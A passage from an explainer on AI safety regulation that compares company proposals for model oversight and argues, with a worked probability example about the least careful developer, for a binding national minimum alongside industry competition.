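| Google | Developers would certify their own models to a body that industry funds and government supervises | No general power to block | Yearly, by established audit firms |
| Microsoft (2023) | A new licensing body | Yes, through licences | As part of licensing |
| Meta | Government would see partly trained models, with no review before release | No | Not mentioned |

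Zuckerberg argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. How much a delay matters depends on the size of that lead. Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at seven months, so the United States could still be ahead after a one-month delay. But the best Chinese open-weight model was only 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026, and repeated delays would add up. Meta's concern is therefore a stronger reason to keep reviews short than to have none.

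Nvidia also has a commercial interest in opposing new rules, because it sells the chips that developers use to train and run their models. Competition and company discretion let firms try different safeguards, but they give a company little reason to pay for protections that benefit only strangers. Meta's and Nvidia's opposition to new rules has not solved that problem.

### The least careful developer

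Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argues that developers need a legal minimum as well as competition, because competition doesn't ensure that they all adopt safe enough practices. He accepts that it can make products safer. Customers complain when a model is unreliable, and once one company fixes a problem, its rivals come under pressure to do the same. But he points out that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic, even though Anthropic often presents such frameworks as a success of the race to the top.

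A hypothetical example shows why the least careful developer matters so much. Suppose Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, Elm has a 5 per cent chance, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then 8.7 per cent. If a race to the top made the four safer companies ten times safer but did not change Elm, that chance would fall to 5.4 per cent. If a law instead brought Elm's risk down to 1 per cent and the others did not change, it would fall to 4.9 per cent.

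The race to the top is still useful when there is a legal minimum, because lawmakers can build on practices that companies tried first, as California's lawmakers did with safety frameworks. But a minimum that lets each developer choose its own thresholds, as California's does, may be too weak to constrain anyone. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that any federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. They also agree that liability alone isn't enough.

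A binding version of the White House accord might be the quickest way to create a national minimum. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering one. Meta and xAI have signed the voluntary accord, which includes external audits, though neither is a founder of the planned standards body. But an American law would have little power over a Chinese developer that publishes its weights at home, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Regulating such developers would require the international agreements in Amodei's third step, or a Chinese law with similar requirements.
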